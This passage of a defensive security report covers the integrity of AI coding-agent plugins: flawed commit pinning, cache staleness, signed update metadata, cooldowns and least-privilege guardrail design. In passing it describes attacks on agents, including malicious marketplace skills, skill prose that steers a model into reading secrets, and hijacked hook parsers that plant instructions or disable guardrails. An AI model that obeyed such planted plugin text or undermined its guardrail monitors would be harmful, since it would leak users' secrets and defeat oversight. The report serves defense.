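It is less clear whether Copilot is still vulnerable. GitHub had apparently not announced a fix by early December 2026, but this is weak evidence that Copilot remains vulnerable, because GitHub could have fixed it without an announcement, as Anthropic did with its own product. In late October, GitHub's plugin reference still described pinned installs as "immune to force-pushes or tag/branch moves", which is true only if Copilot performs the check that was missing.

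The dates are also odd, because the release notes *github/copilot-cli v1.0.70-0* list commit pins as a new feature, apparently in July, about a month after AIR reported the flaw. In June, AIR may have tested another Copilot product or an early version of the feature. If the July date is right, GitHub already had the report when it added commit pins to Copilot CLI.

No public reports of attacks using Plugin4Shell had appeared by early December. This is only moderately reassuring, because an affected harness reported the approved commit regardless of what it had installed. To find a past attack, an investigator would have to compare the files on each machine with the reviewed code, and later updates may have overwritten those files.

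Users of Claude Code and Codex can protect themselves by updating. For the other two agents, Digital Matters recommends controlling who can add plugin sources and knowing which repositories the pins refer to. A company can also copy the reviewed code into its own repository, so that an attacker would need more than control of the original one, but it then has to bring in each security fix itself.

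### What each kind of check proves

Keyhound's users could rely on six kinds of evidence about the code they receive. Suppose the marketplace has reviewed version 2.3.0.

| Evidence | What a successful check proves | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| The version number 2.3.0 | The publisher gave the code this label | That the code is the same as yesterday |
| The Git tag v2.3.0 | The code is what the tag points to now | That the tag pointed there during the review |
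| The commit hash | The code came from the reviewed commit | Who wrote it, or that the files are unchanged since installation |
| A hash of the files | The files are identical to those someone hashed earlier | Who made them, or whether they were safe |
| The publisher's signature | Someone used the publisher's private key to sign these files | That the publisher intended it, or that anyone reviewed this version |
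| A signed record of the build | A particular build service made the package from a particular commit | That the commit was safe |

A version number is the weakest evidence of what a plugin contains because it is only a label. In one Claude Code mode, a command on the user's machine supplies a plugin's folder, and the harness uses the files in place. The harness derives the version from the folder's location and top-level entries, so files deeper inside can change while the version stays the same. A tag is stronger evidence than a version number only if nobody moves it, and the attackers moved Trivy's tags.

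A commit hash is much stronger because of how Git computes it. Git hashes the contents of each file, then a list of the names and hashes in each folder, and finally a record containing the top folder's hash, the previous commit's hash, and the author, date and message. If someone changes one character in Keyhound's password patterns, the file's hash changes, and so does every hash that depends on it, including the commit's. However, the author's name in the commit record is only text that anyone can type. The forged Trivy commits used real developers' names.

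The Plugin4Shell fix compares commits at installation, so it would miss changes that malware makes to Keyhound's cached files a week later. A hash of the files can detect these changes if the harness checks it each time it loads the plugin. skills.sh's *Agent Supply Chain Integrity* describes a tool that records a SHA-256 hash for every file in a plugin's folder and later computes the hashes again. The list of hashes has to be stored somewhere the attacker can't write. A catalogue can also give a hash for a zip archive, but Claude Code uses it to check only the download, not later changes to the unpacked files.

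Each hash approves only one version, so when Keyhound's author releases 2.3.1, someone has to review it and record a new hash. A signature scheme can cover future versions too, because users need only the publisher's public key to check them. A signature also identifies the publisher, or at least the holder of the key. But the signature on an old version with a known flaw stays valid, so an attacker could offer that version as if it were current. The harness would have to check the version as well as the signature.

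Signatures also protect users only if the client acts when verification fails. Salesforce's *Install Trusted Unsigned Plugins Automatically* describes a developer tool that verifies each plugin's signature before installing it. If there is no valid signature, the tool warns the user and installs the plugin only if they accept the risk. That is better than eScan's updater, which installed a file with an invalid signature, but it still leaves the decision to someone who may only want the plugin to work. Refusing to install a guardrail plugin without a valid signature is a safer default.

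A signed build record is a statement, signed by the service that builds a package, that gives the package's hash, source repository and commit. Anyone can use it to check whether the package came from the code they reviewed. A client that required such a record would have rejected LiteLLM's malicious March releases, which apparently bypassed the project's pipeline. It would probably have accepted the October release, which was also malicious, because the pipeline built that release and its record would have been accurate.

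According to skills.sh, agent plugins have no equivalent of npm's build records, the signing service Sigstore, or SLSA, a set of standards for securing builds. The page promotes a tool meant to fill this gap, so it is not a neutral source. However, Anthropic's catalogue format supports the claim, since it has fields for hashes and versions but none for requiring a publisher's signature or a build record.

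The gap matters more for plugins that include compiled programs. If Keyhound includes one, reviewers can't easily tell whether it matches the source code they read, and a build record would help them a great deal. If Keyhound consists of scripts that the harness copies straight from the repository, there is no build to record, and a verified commit hash already connects the installed code to its source.

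### What a correct pin leaves open

Suppose Keyhound's reviewers overlooked a few lines that send every password the plugin finds to its author's server. Every user would receive exactly the code that the marketplace approved, including those lines. The commit hash would match, the files would be unchanged, the author's signature would be valid, and the build record would accurately name the reviewed commit.

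AIR's work suggests that this is a practical concern. Before Plugin4Shell, its researchers built a malicious skill that spread through a marketplace and, by their account, gave them control of more than 26,000 agents. AIR concluded that getting harmful code into a trusted marketplace "is not the hard part". Pinning that skill would only have given everyone the same malicious version.

Reviewing an agent plugin is difficult partly because some of it is ordinary prose. Red Hat warns that text in an otherwise legitimate skill can direct the model to read sensitive files or contact a server, and calls this the one part of a plugin's attack surface with no automated defense. Predicting how a model will follow written instructions is harder than tracing what a script does with a password. Pinning the plugin to a commit hash keeps those instructions the same, but a later model can still interpret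 them differently.

Reviewers also may not see all the code that will run. When Claude Code installs a plugin, it also installs eligible Node.js packages the plugin depends on. As with the older trivy-action hashes, Keyhound's pin does not cover this outside code unless its package list gives exact versions and hashes. Reviewers would have to reject a list that lacks exact versions and hashes, or include the packages in the reviewed copy.

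A marketplace can sometimes stop a bad release before anyone pins it. The Hacker News' *WordPress Blocks Six Backdoored WP Connect Plugins Before Malicious Releases Go Live* (2026) reports that WordPress blocked backdoored new versions of six plugins. Pinning could have kept existing users on the earlier versions, but it could not have shown that the new ones were malicious. It would also have held back a security fix in the same way.

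Pins make later reviews easier. Once reviewers have approved one commit of Keyhound, they can use Git to see exactly what changed between that commit and the next release. They then read perhaps 50 changed lines instead of the whole plugin, and they can be sure that no other file in the repository has changed.

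## Old copies and new releases: plugin caches and the timing of updates

A pin keeps users on a version that someone has reviewed. If the reviewers missed a flaw, a harness that keeps the old copy leaves users exposed until they get the next release. But if that release is malicious, users are safer the later the harness installs it.

### How Claude Code and Cursor store versions

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's plugin cache stores each installed version in its own folder, named after the version. To check for an update, Claude Code compares the installed version with the one the marketplace now offers, and does nothing if they match.

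For most plugins, Claude Code uses the version in the plugin's own manifest or, if there is none, the version in the marketplace's catalogue. If both are missing, it uses the commit hash for a plugin from Git and the file's hash for a zip archive. An npm plugin with neither gets the version "unknown", which would stay the same from one release to the next.

After a plugin update, Claude Code keeps the old folder for about 14 days so that sessions already using it don't break. Reloading plugins moves those sessions' hooks to the new code, but background watchers run the old code until the session restarts. Anthropic's *Discover and install prebuilt plugins* adds that if a reload would make the model reread the whole conversation, Claude Code shows a warning instead of applying it, and the user has to force the reload. An agent that works for days in one session can therefore run with an outdated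 guardrail for days.

Msusu asked on Cursor's forum how updates to its public marketplace reach users (*Plugin updates, local overrides, and cursor.directory trust boundary. Documentation gaps*). Cursor's staff replied that the editor picks up each reviewed update at its next refresh, for example when the user returns to the editor window. Cursor records the exact commit internally and replaces the whole old version. It has no screen that compares the installed version with the latest one, and users can't choose a version to keep.

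### How a stale copy survives

The simplest reason a plugin stays out of date is an unchanged version label, which makes Claude Code skip a release even if it contains a fix. The label in the plugin's manifest also overrides the one in the catalogue without a warning, so if a marketplace owner raises the version only in the catalogue, it has no effect.

This rule can also keep malware installed. Suppose a thief publishes version 2.3.1 of Keyhound, the invented plugin that searches for passwords, and the author then restores the clean files under the same version number. New users get the clean files, but everyone who installed the thief's version keeps it. To replace those copies, the author has to release the clean files under a different number, such as 2.3.2. Leaving out the version number avoids the problem for a plugin from Git, because Claude Code then compares commit hashes.

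A refresh can also fail without the user noticing. Anthropic says Claude Code's background refresh normally can't use the stored login for a private marketplace over HTTPS. When the refresh fails, Claude Code tries to download the whole marketplace again with the login, but downloading a large repository can exceed the two-minute limit. On a machine without a network connection, both attempts fail in every session. Administrators can set Claude Code to keep the existing copy when a refresh fails, so a guardrail keeps running but isn't updated.

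Claude Code notifies the user after a successful update, so a user who sees no notice can't easily tell whether there was no update or the refresh failed. Augment Code, which makes another coding agent, says its agent logs failed updates but never shows them to the user. Hiding them spares people a warning every time they work offline, but for a guardrail plugin, a warning after several days of failed updates would be worth the interruption.

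Withdrawing a plugin is harder than updating it because the harness has to stop using something it already has. A marketplace owner can delete a plugin from the catalogue and record it as removed. Since version 2.1.193, Claude Code then drops the plugin from the user's settings at the next start and shows a notice. The record has no field for a reason, so a retired formatter and a hijacked guardrail would look the same to the user. The record also applies to a whole plugin, not one bad version, and it reaches only machines whose refresh succeeds.

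An uninstalled plugin's files stay on disk for about 14 days. If it was the user's last plugin, the cleanup stops and the files remain until the user installs another. The leftover files are mostly harmless because Claude Code no longer loads them, and finding them during an investigation doesn't prove that the plugin is still active.

The problem is more serious for companies that build plugins into container images. Claude Code treats these preinstalled copies as read-only and doesn't update them automatically. Each time Claude Code starts, the image's list of marketplaces overrides matching entries in the user's settings. A user can disable a withdrawn plugin, but the old copy stays in the image until an administrator builds a new image.

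### A report of plugins stuck in Cursor

A 2026 report on Cursor's forum, */add-plugin GitHub imports can get stuck on stale plugin versions*, describes a plugin that a user could neither update nor permanently remove. The user had imported it directly from a GitHub repository. Cursor created a personal marketplace for the repository but installed an old commit, although newer releases existed. The marketplace's page showed a recent "last updated" time. Importing the plugin again installed the same old commit.

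The user then removed the marketplace, but it returned after a restart. Deleting the cached files didn't help, because Cursor recreated them with the same old version. The user found that one folder could contain a newer copy of the marketplace while Cursor kept loading the plugin from another. That would explain the misleading date, which may have been the catalogue's and not the installed plugin's.

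A member of Cursor's staff reproduced the stuck version, said the problem appeared specific to this kind of import, and passed it to the engineers. The staff member recommended the workaround the user had already found, downloading the repository and loading it as a local development plugin, but did not address the returning marketplaces. As of July 27, 2026, the thread contained no report of a fix, though Cursor may have fixed the problem without updating the thread.

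This is a user's bug report, and nobody in the thread described an attack or a flaw in the old version. Cursor confirmed that the version was stuck, but only one user reported the returning marketplaces. If the plugin had been a guardrail with a known flaw, though, the user would have had no normal way to get the fix, and the displayed date would have made a fix seem unnecessary. The workaround also requires the user to fetch every later update by hand.

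### How The Update Framework reveals old information

In all these cases, the harness can't detect whether nothing has changed or the changes aren't reaching it. A signature doesn't help, because the signature on an old catalogue stays valid. The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for update systems, addresses this problem by adding expiry dates and version counters to the signed files that describe the available software. It also divides the signing among four roles.

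| Role | What it signs | What a thief could do with this role's keys alone |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that clients should trust for every role | Replace the other roles' keys and take over the system |
| Targets | The hash and size of each plugin file | Sign a malicious file, which clients ignore until the snapshot and timestamp roles include it |
| Snapshot | The current version number of each targets list | Nothing, until the timestamp role includes the false snapshot |
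| Timestamp | A short statement that identifies the current snapshot | Make old information look current until the other files expire |

Suppose Keyhound's marketplace uses TUF and signs a new timestamp statement every few hours, each valid for 24 hours. At 9:00 on Monday, a user's harness receives statement 480, signed a moment earlier. At noon, Keyhound's author releases 2.3.1 to fix a flaw. An attacker who controls the user's connection wants to keep the flawed version in place and has two options.

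The attacker can send an older statement, such as number 470, but the harness has already recorded 480 and rejects the lower number immediately. The attacker can also keep sending 480, whose signature and number are both valid. This works until the statement expires at 9:00 on Tuesday, when the harness detects that its information is out of date. The attacker can't write a new statement without the timestamp key.

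According to its documentation, Claude Code checks only whether two versions differ, not which is newer, so if someone served it an old catalogue, it could treat an older Keyhound as an update. TUF's counters prevent this. They number the signed lists rather than the plugin, so the publisher can still return to an earlier version on purpose. To go back to Keyhound 2.3.0, the marketplace signs a new, higher-numbered list that names that version.

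The roles are separate because some keys have to be easy to reach. A server must sign timestamps around the clock, so an intruder on that server may get the timestamp key. The people responsible for the root keys can keep them offline and require several holders to sign together. This protection weakens if one automated system holds the keys for the other three roles and signs whatever it receives.

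When the information expires, a harness should warn the user and refuse new installations, but it should probably keep the installed guardrail running, because disabling it would give an attacker an easy way to remove it. An expiry date would also reveal a blocked update like the one UnDefend caused in Microsoft Defender, unless the attacker had tampered with the part of the program that reads the date, as the eScan malware did.

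TUF needs a roughly correct clock, and a new installation has no earlier version number to compare against. TUF also verifies only that information is current and signed with the right keys. LiteLLM's malicious version 1.107.0, published in October 2026, would probably have passed these checks because, unlike the two malicious versions from March, it came from the project's own pipeline.

### A worked example: waiting an hour, a day or a week

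A harness can reduce the risk of a malicious release by waiting before it installs anything new. If a bad version is available for *W* hours and the harness waits *D* hours, users can install it for only *W* − *D* hours, or not at all if *D* is at least as long as *W*. The table applies this calculation to four of the earlier incidents. The last row shows how long a Defender user would have gone without the BlueHammer fix after the exploit became public.

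| Case | No delay | 1 hour | 1 day | 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eScan | About 2 hours | About 1 hour | None | None |
| guardrails-ai | About 2 hours | About 1 hour | None | None |
| Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace | Just over 11 hours | Just over 10 hours | None | None |
| Cyberhaven's extension | 23 to 25 hours | 22 to 24 hours | None, or about an hour | None |
| BlueHammer fix | 11 days | 11 days and 1 hour | 12 days | 18 days |

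An hour's delay would have halved the first two windows and barely changed the others. A day would have been enough for three of the four. It is unclear whether a day would have been enough for Cyberhaven. The store removed the package a little over 23 hours after the malicious code became active, but the code stayed active for about 25 hours, and the store may have offered the package before then. A week would have been enough for all four.

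Ever longer update delays stop reducing exposure to bad releases but keep postponing fixes. In these cases, extending the delay from one day to seven removes at most about an hour of exposure to a bad release but adds six days without the BlueHammer fix. Attackers were already using that flaw, and a seven-day delay would have made the time between exploit and fix 64% longer. The same delay would be even less suitable for Defender's malware definitions, because users would always be about 21 updates behind.

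Four incidents are too few to set a general number, and the comparison rests on three assumptions.

The first is that someone else detects the bad release while the harness waits. Cyberhaven did so within about a day, and the maintainers of guardrails-ai did so within about two hours. But another extension in the Cyberhaven campaign carried malicious code for almost five months, so a week's delay would only have postponed the infection.

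The comparison also holds only if the publisher or marketplace withdraws the release and the harness checks for this just before installing. A harness that downloads the file on the first day and installs it on the seventh without checking again gets no benefit from the delay.

Finally, the harness needs the actual date the files appeared. The Cursor row is therefore a best case. The attacker put altered files in the cache under Anthropic's version numbers, so a harness that relied on Anthropic's release date could have accepted them immediately. An attacker with access to an update server like eScan's might also be able to set the release date.

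Moved tags break this last assumption in the same way. When the attackers moved Trivy's tags, labels that developers had used for months pointed to new code. A harness that measured the age of the label would have found it old enough. Checking the commit date would not have helped, because the attackers had copied the original dates. A package registry's record of the upload time is better evidence, as long as the attacker doesn't control the registry.

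A harness can avoid relying on either date by recording when it first encountered each hash. If a known tag points to an unrecorded hash, the waiting period starts again. A new user's harness has no records, so it would have to wait the full period or get the first-seen time from a trusted service.

### The argument over cooldowns

Programmers call this kind of delay a dependency cooldown. William Woodruff made the best-known case for it in a November 2025 blog post. Brockmeier (2026), in *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*, reports that Woodruff examined ten prominent supply-chain attacks and found that the attackers usually had less than a week before someone detected them. Woodruff therefore recommended a seven-day cooldown and estimated that cooldowns would reduce exposure by 80 to 90%. Willison (2025) quotes him as saying that most people can adopt them for free.

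GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* supports the basic pattern with a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026. In several, registries pulled the malicious versions within hours. Both samples consist of attacks that people noticed and wrote about, which are more likely to have been found quickly. Woodruff's percentage is therefore better read as describing conspicuous attacks than all attacks. GitHub warns that a cooldown does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system.

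The day after Woodruff's post, insanitybit (2025) replied in *on dependency cooldowns* that "the only thing true here is that they are easy". Although insanitybit accepts that people needn't rush to install the latest version, he or she doubts that waiting solves the problem of malicious packages. This doubt is fair if "solves" means stopping determined attackers, but Woodruff had not claimed that cooldowns do this, and he called them no panacea.

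Another objection is that a cooldown works only while other people don't use one. Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, argued that the method depends on "the pain and suffering of others", who install new releases first and get hacked. Woodruff answered that security companies do most of the detecting and have a financial reason to find malware quickly. He also thought it unrealistic that everyone would wait.

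The cases support both the argument for delaying updates and the argument against it. Cyberhaven's own security team found its hijacked extension, and the guardrails-ai maintainers found their malicious release. But a user who had installed the LiteLLM package discovered the March attack on it. If nearly everyone had waited, that discovery would probably have come later.

Paterson prefers an upload queue, in which the registry holds each new release for a while before distributing it. Scanners and volunteers could examine the release during that time, and the registry could alert the maintainers, who would notice a release they hadn't made. A queue would probably have helped guardrails-ai, where the attacker published with a stolen token, but it would not have helped with eScan or Cursor, because those attackers changed the files on the distributor's side. A plugin marketplace that reviews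 each commit before pinning it already works much like an upload queue. Woodruff agreed that queues would be better but thought programmers would be reluctant to give up instant publication.

Cooldowns have since spread. PyPI suggested them as a protection in its report on the LiteLLM attack, according to Brockmeier. In *package managers need to cool down*, Nesbitt (2026) surveyed which tools support them and found at least ten names for the setting. On July 14, 2026, GitHub announced a three-day default cooldown for Dependabot, its tool for proposing updates to a project's packages (*Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026).

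In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot. By the end of April 2026, before the new default, 135 had adopted a cooldown. The most common general delay was seven days, which made up 64% of the settings that specified one. This is weak evidence that seven days is best, because many projects were responding to a warning from an automated code checker, and Tanaka and colleagues stress that they did not test which delay works best.

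Their study also found that a cooldown can fail without anyone noticing. One project used a setting name that Dependabot didn't recognize, so the cooldown delayed nothing. In two others, Dependabot didn't support the setting for one type of package and stopped running, which blocked good updates as well as bad ones until the maintainers removed the setting.

Claude Code's plugin settings appear to have no minimum age for releases. Automatic updates are either on or off for each marketplace, and Claude Code checks for them within ten minutes of the start of a session. An organization can create its own delay by using two marketplaces, one for the latest version and one for a version that has been in use for a while. The two releases must have different version labels, or Claude Code treats them as identical and skips the update.

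### A separate path for urgent fixes and withdrawals

A single delay for all updates would hold back the BlueHammer fix as long as a cosmetic change. Dependabot therefore applies its cooldown only to ordinary updates and proposes security updates immediately. Some projects in the study by Tanaka and colleagues made similar exceptions. One exempted security-critical libraries such as cryptographic packages, and another set a shorter delay for the packages that supply its vulnerability data. A guardrail plugin's detection rules resemble that data more than they resemble ordinary code, so they also need a shorter delay, with a staged release to catch mistakes.

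The difficulty is deciding who may call an update urgent. A reader of Brockmeier's article pointed out that if maintainers can trigger instant upgrades, a malicious maintainer can bypass the delay. Someone who has stolen a maintainer's account could do the same by labelling malware as a security fix. Another reader suggested requiring a public vulnerability report with each urgent upload, but a third objected that anyone can file one. The report would still help by drawing attention to a release that an attacker wants people to overlook.

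It is safer to have someone other than the publisher approve the exception. For Keyhound, the marketplace's reviewers could read the few changed lines and sign the urgent release with a key that the author doesn't have. An attacker would then need to deceive or compromise two parties. A small marketplace may not have the staff to do this at night and on holidays. It could instead show users the fix and the stated reason for it, and let them decide whether to install it early.

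Withdrawals should take effect immediately, because a seven-day delay would be particularly harmful to someone who already had the malicious version, for example from installing it by hand. Cyberhaven's clean version was itself an automatic update, so delaying every release by a week would have left the malicious code running for another week. Once a marketplace withdraws a version, the harness should stop loading it, return to the last version that the marketplace still approves, and tell the user why.

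An attacker could also misuse this path by withdrawing a guardrail to leave the agent unprotected. The marketplace should therefore sign each withdrawal, and the harness should pause the agent's riskier actions if no approved version is left. A false withdrawal would then interrupt people's work but would not silently remove their protection.

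## Designing a monitor that needs less privilege

A vendor can limit what a monitor can do on a user's machine, so that a flaw or a malicious update causes less harm. This complements pins, delays and withdrawals, which control which version of the monitor reaches the machine. Microsoft limited Defender this way in 2018 by building a sandbox for its file parsing, and since 2024 it has worked with other vendors to move security products out of the Windows kernel. Google changed how Chrome extensions block web requests, so that most now give the browser a list of rules in advance and no longer have to read each request.

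### Defender's sandbox

Defender originally did all its scanning in a process with SYSTEM permissions, so any exploitable bug in its parsers was a high risk, as Stevens noted in *Windows Defender's Sandbox* (2018).

In October 2018, Microsoft announced that it had divided the work between two processes. One keeps full permissions because it has to reach any file on the machine. The other runs in a sandbox with low permissions and does the riskiest work, such as scanning untrusted files and unpacking archives. When the sandboxed process needs part of a file, it requests it from the privileged one. Giving the sandboxed process direct access to the open file would have been faster, but in many cases would also have given it significant permissions. Both processes read the malware definitions from shared files that they can't change while running.

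An attacker who exploits a parsing error in a sandboxed scanner controls a process that can do very little to the rest of the machine, though the attacker could probably still make it report a malicious file as clean. Such a sandbox would have greatly reduced the harm from Symantec's parsing errors.

Defender's sandbox would probably not have stopped BlueHammer or RedSun, which exploited what Defender does with suspicious files. Microsoft deliberately left disinfection, which tries to restore an infected program to its original contents, in the privileged process. Otherwise, an attacker who took over the sandbox could have used disinfection to change programs in unexpected ways.

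The main objection to sandboxing an antivirus engine is speed. Other programs often have to wait while the engine inspects a file, and each exchange between the two processes adds to the wait. Microsoft limited the number of exchanges and timed them for moments when the delay would matter least, such as when the computer was already reading from the disk. Microsoft's announcement includes no measurements of the remaining delay.

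Microsoft planned to turn the sandbox on gradually. But in June 2026, its documentation still listed steps for administrators to enable the sandbox with a machine-wide setting and a restart, so it appears to be off by default on at least some machines. When the sandbox is off, the privileged process does the parsing.

### Moving security products out of the Windows kernel

Windows runs ordinary applications in user mode, where a crash normally stops only one program. After CrowdStrike's faulty rules crashed millions of machines through a kernel driver, Microsoft and other vendors began designing a way for security products to do more of their work in user mode.

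Vendors used kernel drivers because, according to Microsoft, a driver can observe the whole system and load early enough to detect malware that starts before ordinary programs. It can also be faster, and it is harder to disable, even for an intruder with administrator rights. Sophos' *Standing on the Windows platform, waiting for change* describes the five drivers the company used in 2024. One of them can pause an action until a Sophos program outside the kernel returns a decision. For other events, it queues a record and lets the action continue, which is faster but means Sophos can't block it.

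The replacement is the Windows endpoint security platform. Windows collects the events and does any blocking, while the vendor's product receives the events in user mode and decides what to block. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private preview for selected vendors. The platform became generally available on Windows 11 on November 17, 2026, according to Microsoft's *What's next*. The first release covers files, running programs, the registry (where Windows stores settings) and the Object Manager, which keeps track of system resources.

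On this platform, a mistake like CrowdStrike's would normally crash only the vendor's own program. Windows also has recovery mechanisms for a product or rule that causes problems during startup. A vendor could still send out a rule that blocks a hospital's patient database, because blocking programs is one of the platform's purposes.

Independent experts and vendors raised three main objections while the work was under way. The first came from Pavel Yosifovich, an expert on Windows architecture, who told Cybersecurity Dive that user-mode software learns about a new program only after it has started. A program that does its damage quickly could finish before the security product reacts. Microsoft says products on the new platform can block the events they receive, which should answer this objection if Windows holds the action until the product decides. The second objection was speed, and holding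 actions takes time. Tony Anscombe of the antivirus company ESET worried that customers with slower computers would start turning protections off.

The third objection was tampering. Jeff Tang, a Windows security consultant, pointed out that a security product in user mode is "on the same level as the thing you're trying to monitor", so the product and the malware have an equal chance of stopping each other. Windows already has a protected type of process for antivirus products, but Sophos called that protection incomplete because a malicious kernel driver can shut down even a protected process, and intruders can still uninstall or alter a product that doesn't actively defend itself. Sophos asked for stronger protection for a product's files and settings, and for a way to block unauthorized drivers.

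At a Microsoft summit in September 2024, ESET insisted that "kernel access remains an option" for security products, and Microsoft has so far allowed it. CRN's *Microsoft Won’t Evict Security Vendors From The Windows Kernel Anytime Soon* reported no sign that year that the new method would become compulsory. Apple was stricter on macOS. According to Sophos, Apple introduced replacement interfaces a year before requiring them, and its next major release removed kernel access for every vendor. A deadline removes all the drivers from the kernel sooner, but vendors then lose any function that the new interfaces don't support.

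The move out of the Windows kernel is only partial. *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (Cimpanu, 2026) lists eight vendors preparing updated products. Bitdefender and Sophos planned theirs for the end of 2026. CrowdStrike, ESET, SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI gave dates in the first half of 2027, as did Microsoft for a preview version of Defender. Cimpanu adds that Microsoft involved its competitors in the design partly to avoid accusations of favoring Defender.

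CrowdStrike says the platform will "augment the kernel-level protection" in Falcon, which implies that Falcon will keep at least some kernel code. Microsoft's list of areas for the first release also doesn't include network traffic, which two of Sophos's five drivers handled. A product that still reads frequently updated rules in even one driver could crash Windows the way Falcon did. The new platform will therefore only reduce the risk of such crashes at first, and the reduction will depend on which functions each vendor moves out of the kernel.

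### Chrome's declared blocking rules

Ad blockers and many security extensions used to work through a Chrome interface called webRequest. Before sending a request, Chrome passed the request's details to the extension and waited for a response. The extension could run any code to decide whether to block or redirect the request, and it received the address of everything the browser loaded on the sites it had access to.

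Under Manifest V3, Google's current format for Chrome extensions, most extensions must use declarativeNetRequest to block requests. The extension gives Chrome a list of rules, such as "block scripts from this address", and Chrome checks each request against the list. An extension that only blocks doesn't need to see the requests or have permission to read web pages, and Chrome doesn't have to wait for the extension's code. Extensions that a company installs on its employees' browsers can still use the old method, in which the extension's own code checks each request.

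Declared rules limit detection because they can test only what Chrome's rule format supports. Raymond Hill, who develops the ad blocker uBlock Origin, objected that developers could no longer invent their own ways of deciding what to block. Chrome also limits the number of rules, and the limit Google first proposed was too low for some widely used blocking lists. Google raised the limit and let extensions add some rules while running. Hill now also publishes uBlock Origin Lite, which uses declared rules and has fewer features than the original.

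Critics also pointed out that Google kept the part of webRequest that lets extensions watch requests without blocking them. A malicious extension can still ask for permission to watch, so the change doesn't stop malicious extensions in general. It is more useful when someone hijacks an honest blocker. If the blocker never had permission to read pages, the attacker's update has to request it, and Chrome then disables the extension until the user agrees. Cyberhaven's attacker didn't face this obstacle because the genuine extension already had the necessary permissions.

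### The four jobs of a guardrail plugin

Guardrail plugins could use the same methods. An ordinary hook usually does four jobs in one script, but each job needs different permissions.

- Collecting events means getting the tool call and any file that the call would send or change. The collector has to read both but only passes on copies, so it doesn't need to write files or use the network.
- Parsing turns those copies into a short description in a fixed format. The parser handles files that strangers may have written, so it is the part most likely to meet hostile input. It needs no access to the disk or network.
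- Deciding means comparing the description with a policy and returning an answer. This takes read access to the policy, and network access only if a remote service makes the decision.
- Enforcing means stopping the call. The enforcer needs control over the agent's actions, but it doesn't have to read the files or contact any server.

Claude Code already does most of the work of collecting events and blocking actions for its hooks, so a plugin could supply only the parser, the decider and the policy. Windows now does the same two jobs for security products. Chrome also does the parsing and deciding, so a blocker supplies only the policy.

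Claude Code's hooks have all the user's permissions, whatever their task. A plugin's author can run the hook's parser in a sandbox without network access, which would limit the damage from a malicious file. But someone who steals the author's account can publish a version without the sandbox. To limit the damage from a malicious update as well, the harness or the operating system has to restrict the plugin from outside.

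Testing has the same weakness. Red Hat advises plugin authors to test the claims they make. For example, if a plugin claims never to use the network, a test should fail when it makes a connection. Such tests are a good way to find the author's own mistakes, but an attacker who controls the repository can delete the tests.

### A worked example: keeping secrets in a project

Suppose a user asks an agent to report a bug, and the agent tries to upload a log file to a public website. The log contains the project's database password. Keyhound, the invented plugin that searches tool calls for passwords, has to stop the upload. The command contains only the name of the file, so Keyhound can't find the password by reading the command alone.

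In a design with fewer permissions, the check could go like this:

1. The harness holds the upload and passes the command to Keyhound's parser, which runs in a sandbox.
2. The parser finds that the command would send the log file, and requests its contents.
3. The harness confirms that the file is inside the project and isn't a link to a file elsewhere. It then passes a copy to the parser and makes sure that the upload can send only the version it copied.
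4. The parser finds the password and reports "database password, line 212" to the decider, without the password itself.
5. The decider looks up the policy, which forbids sending database passwords, and returns "deny" with the number of a standard reason.
6. The harness blocks the upload and shows the model the standard text for that reason.

The standard text matters because the model reads it. If the parser could write its own explanation, an attacker who took over the parser could use that explanation to give the agent instructions, much as Hookify passed planted text to the model.

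The table compares the permissions of an ordinary hook with those of each part of this design. The updater is a separate program that downloads new rules.

| Part | Can read | Can write or return | Network | What an attacker who took it over would gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hook | All the user's files and environment variables | Any file the user can change, and decisions | Any server | The user's files and keys, and a way to send them out |
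| Parser | The tool call and the project files it would send | Types of secret and line numbers | None | A view of those files, and the power to hide a secret or report a false one |
| Decider | The parser's report and the policy | "No objection", "ask" or "deny", with a reason number | None | The power to ignore every leak or block every call |
| Updater | Its own rule files | New rule files | The vendor's server | The power to hold back new rules, if the other parts check the vendor's signature |
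| Harness | All the user's files | Any file the user can change, and the agent's actions | Any server | Full control, as it would without Keyhound |

Apart from the harness, no part has both a project's secrets and access to the network. If a malformed log file gave an attacker control of the parser, the attacker could see the password but couldn't send it anywhere directly. The attacker could make the parser report that the log contained nothing, and the upload would then go ahead, as it would have if the user had never installed Keyhound. With the ordinary hook, the same flaw could also expose the user's cloud keys and private files from other projects.

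When the decider returns "no objection", the call still goes through the normal permission step, so an attacker who took over the decider couldn't use it to skip the user's permission prompts.

Some risk remains however the author divides the work. Keyhound can't recognize a password without reading it, so some part of it has to handle secrets. A version that looked only at file names would need less access but would miss the password in the log. As long as Keyhound can stop an upload, a mistake or an attacker can make it block harmless work too. A version that only warned would avoid this, but the warning might come after the password was public.

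The design also has a gap when the agent runs a script that opens its own connection, because the command doesn't show what the script will send. The harness would have to run such scripts without network access or ask the user first, and frequent questions would annoy users on a project whose tests use the network.

The extra processes should cause less delay than they do in Defender, because an agent makes far fewer tool calls than a computer opens files, and the model's replies often take seconds anyway. Development will probably be a bigger problem than delay, since Windows, macOS and Linux have different sandboxes. It would make more sense for the harness's developer to build this once than for each plugin's author to build it separately.

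### Failing open or closed

Suppose Keyhound's parser crashes while reading the log. If Keyhound fails open, the upload goes ahead, so anyone who can add a file to the project can get it past the check by making it crash the parser. If Keyhound fails closed, a damaged but harmless file can stop the agent's work.

Whether a failed check should block the agent depends on the action. Nobody can reliably take back a password after the agent has sent it to a public website, so uploads should fail closed. If the agent is only sorting files inside the project, a failed search for secrets matters much less, and the work can continue with a warning. When a person is present, the harness can describe the failure and ask what to do. In an automated build, nobody is there to answer, so the harness should stop the upload and record the reason.

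If a set of rules is faulty, failing closed would stop all of Keyhound's users at once. The harness could instead return to the last set of rules that worked and tell the user. It should do this only after crashes on several unrelated calls, because otherwise a single malicious file could bring back old rules with a known gap.

Keyhound should also not retry the file outside the sandbox after a crash. Defender moves its parsing back into the privileged process when an administrator turns the sandbox off, which keeps the computer protected from ordinary malware. If Keyhound did this automatically after a crash, an attacker whose file caused the crash would get a second attempt, this time against a process with more permissions.

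### Local checks and remote services

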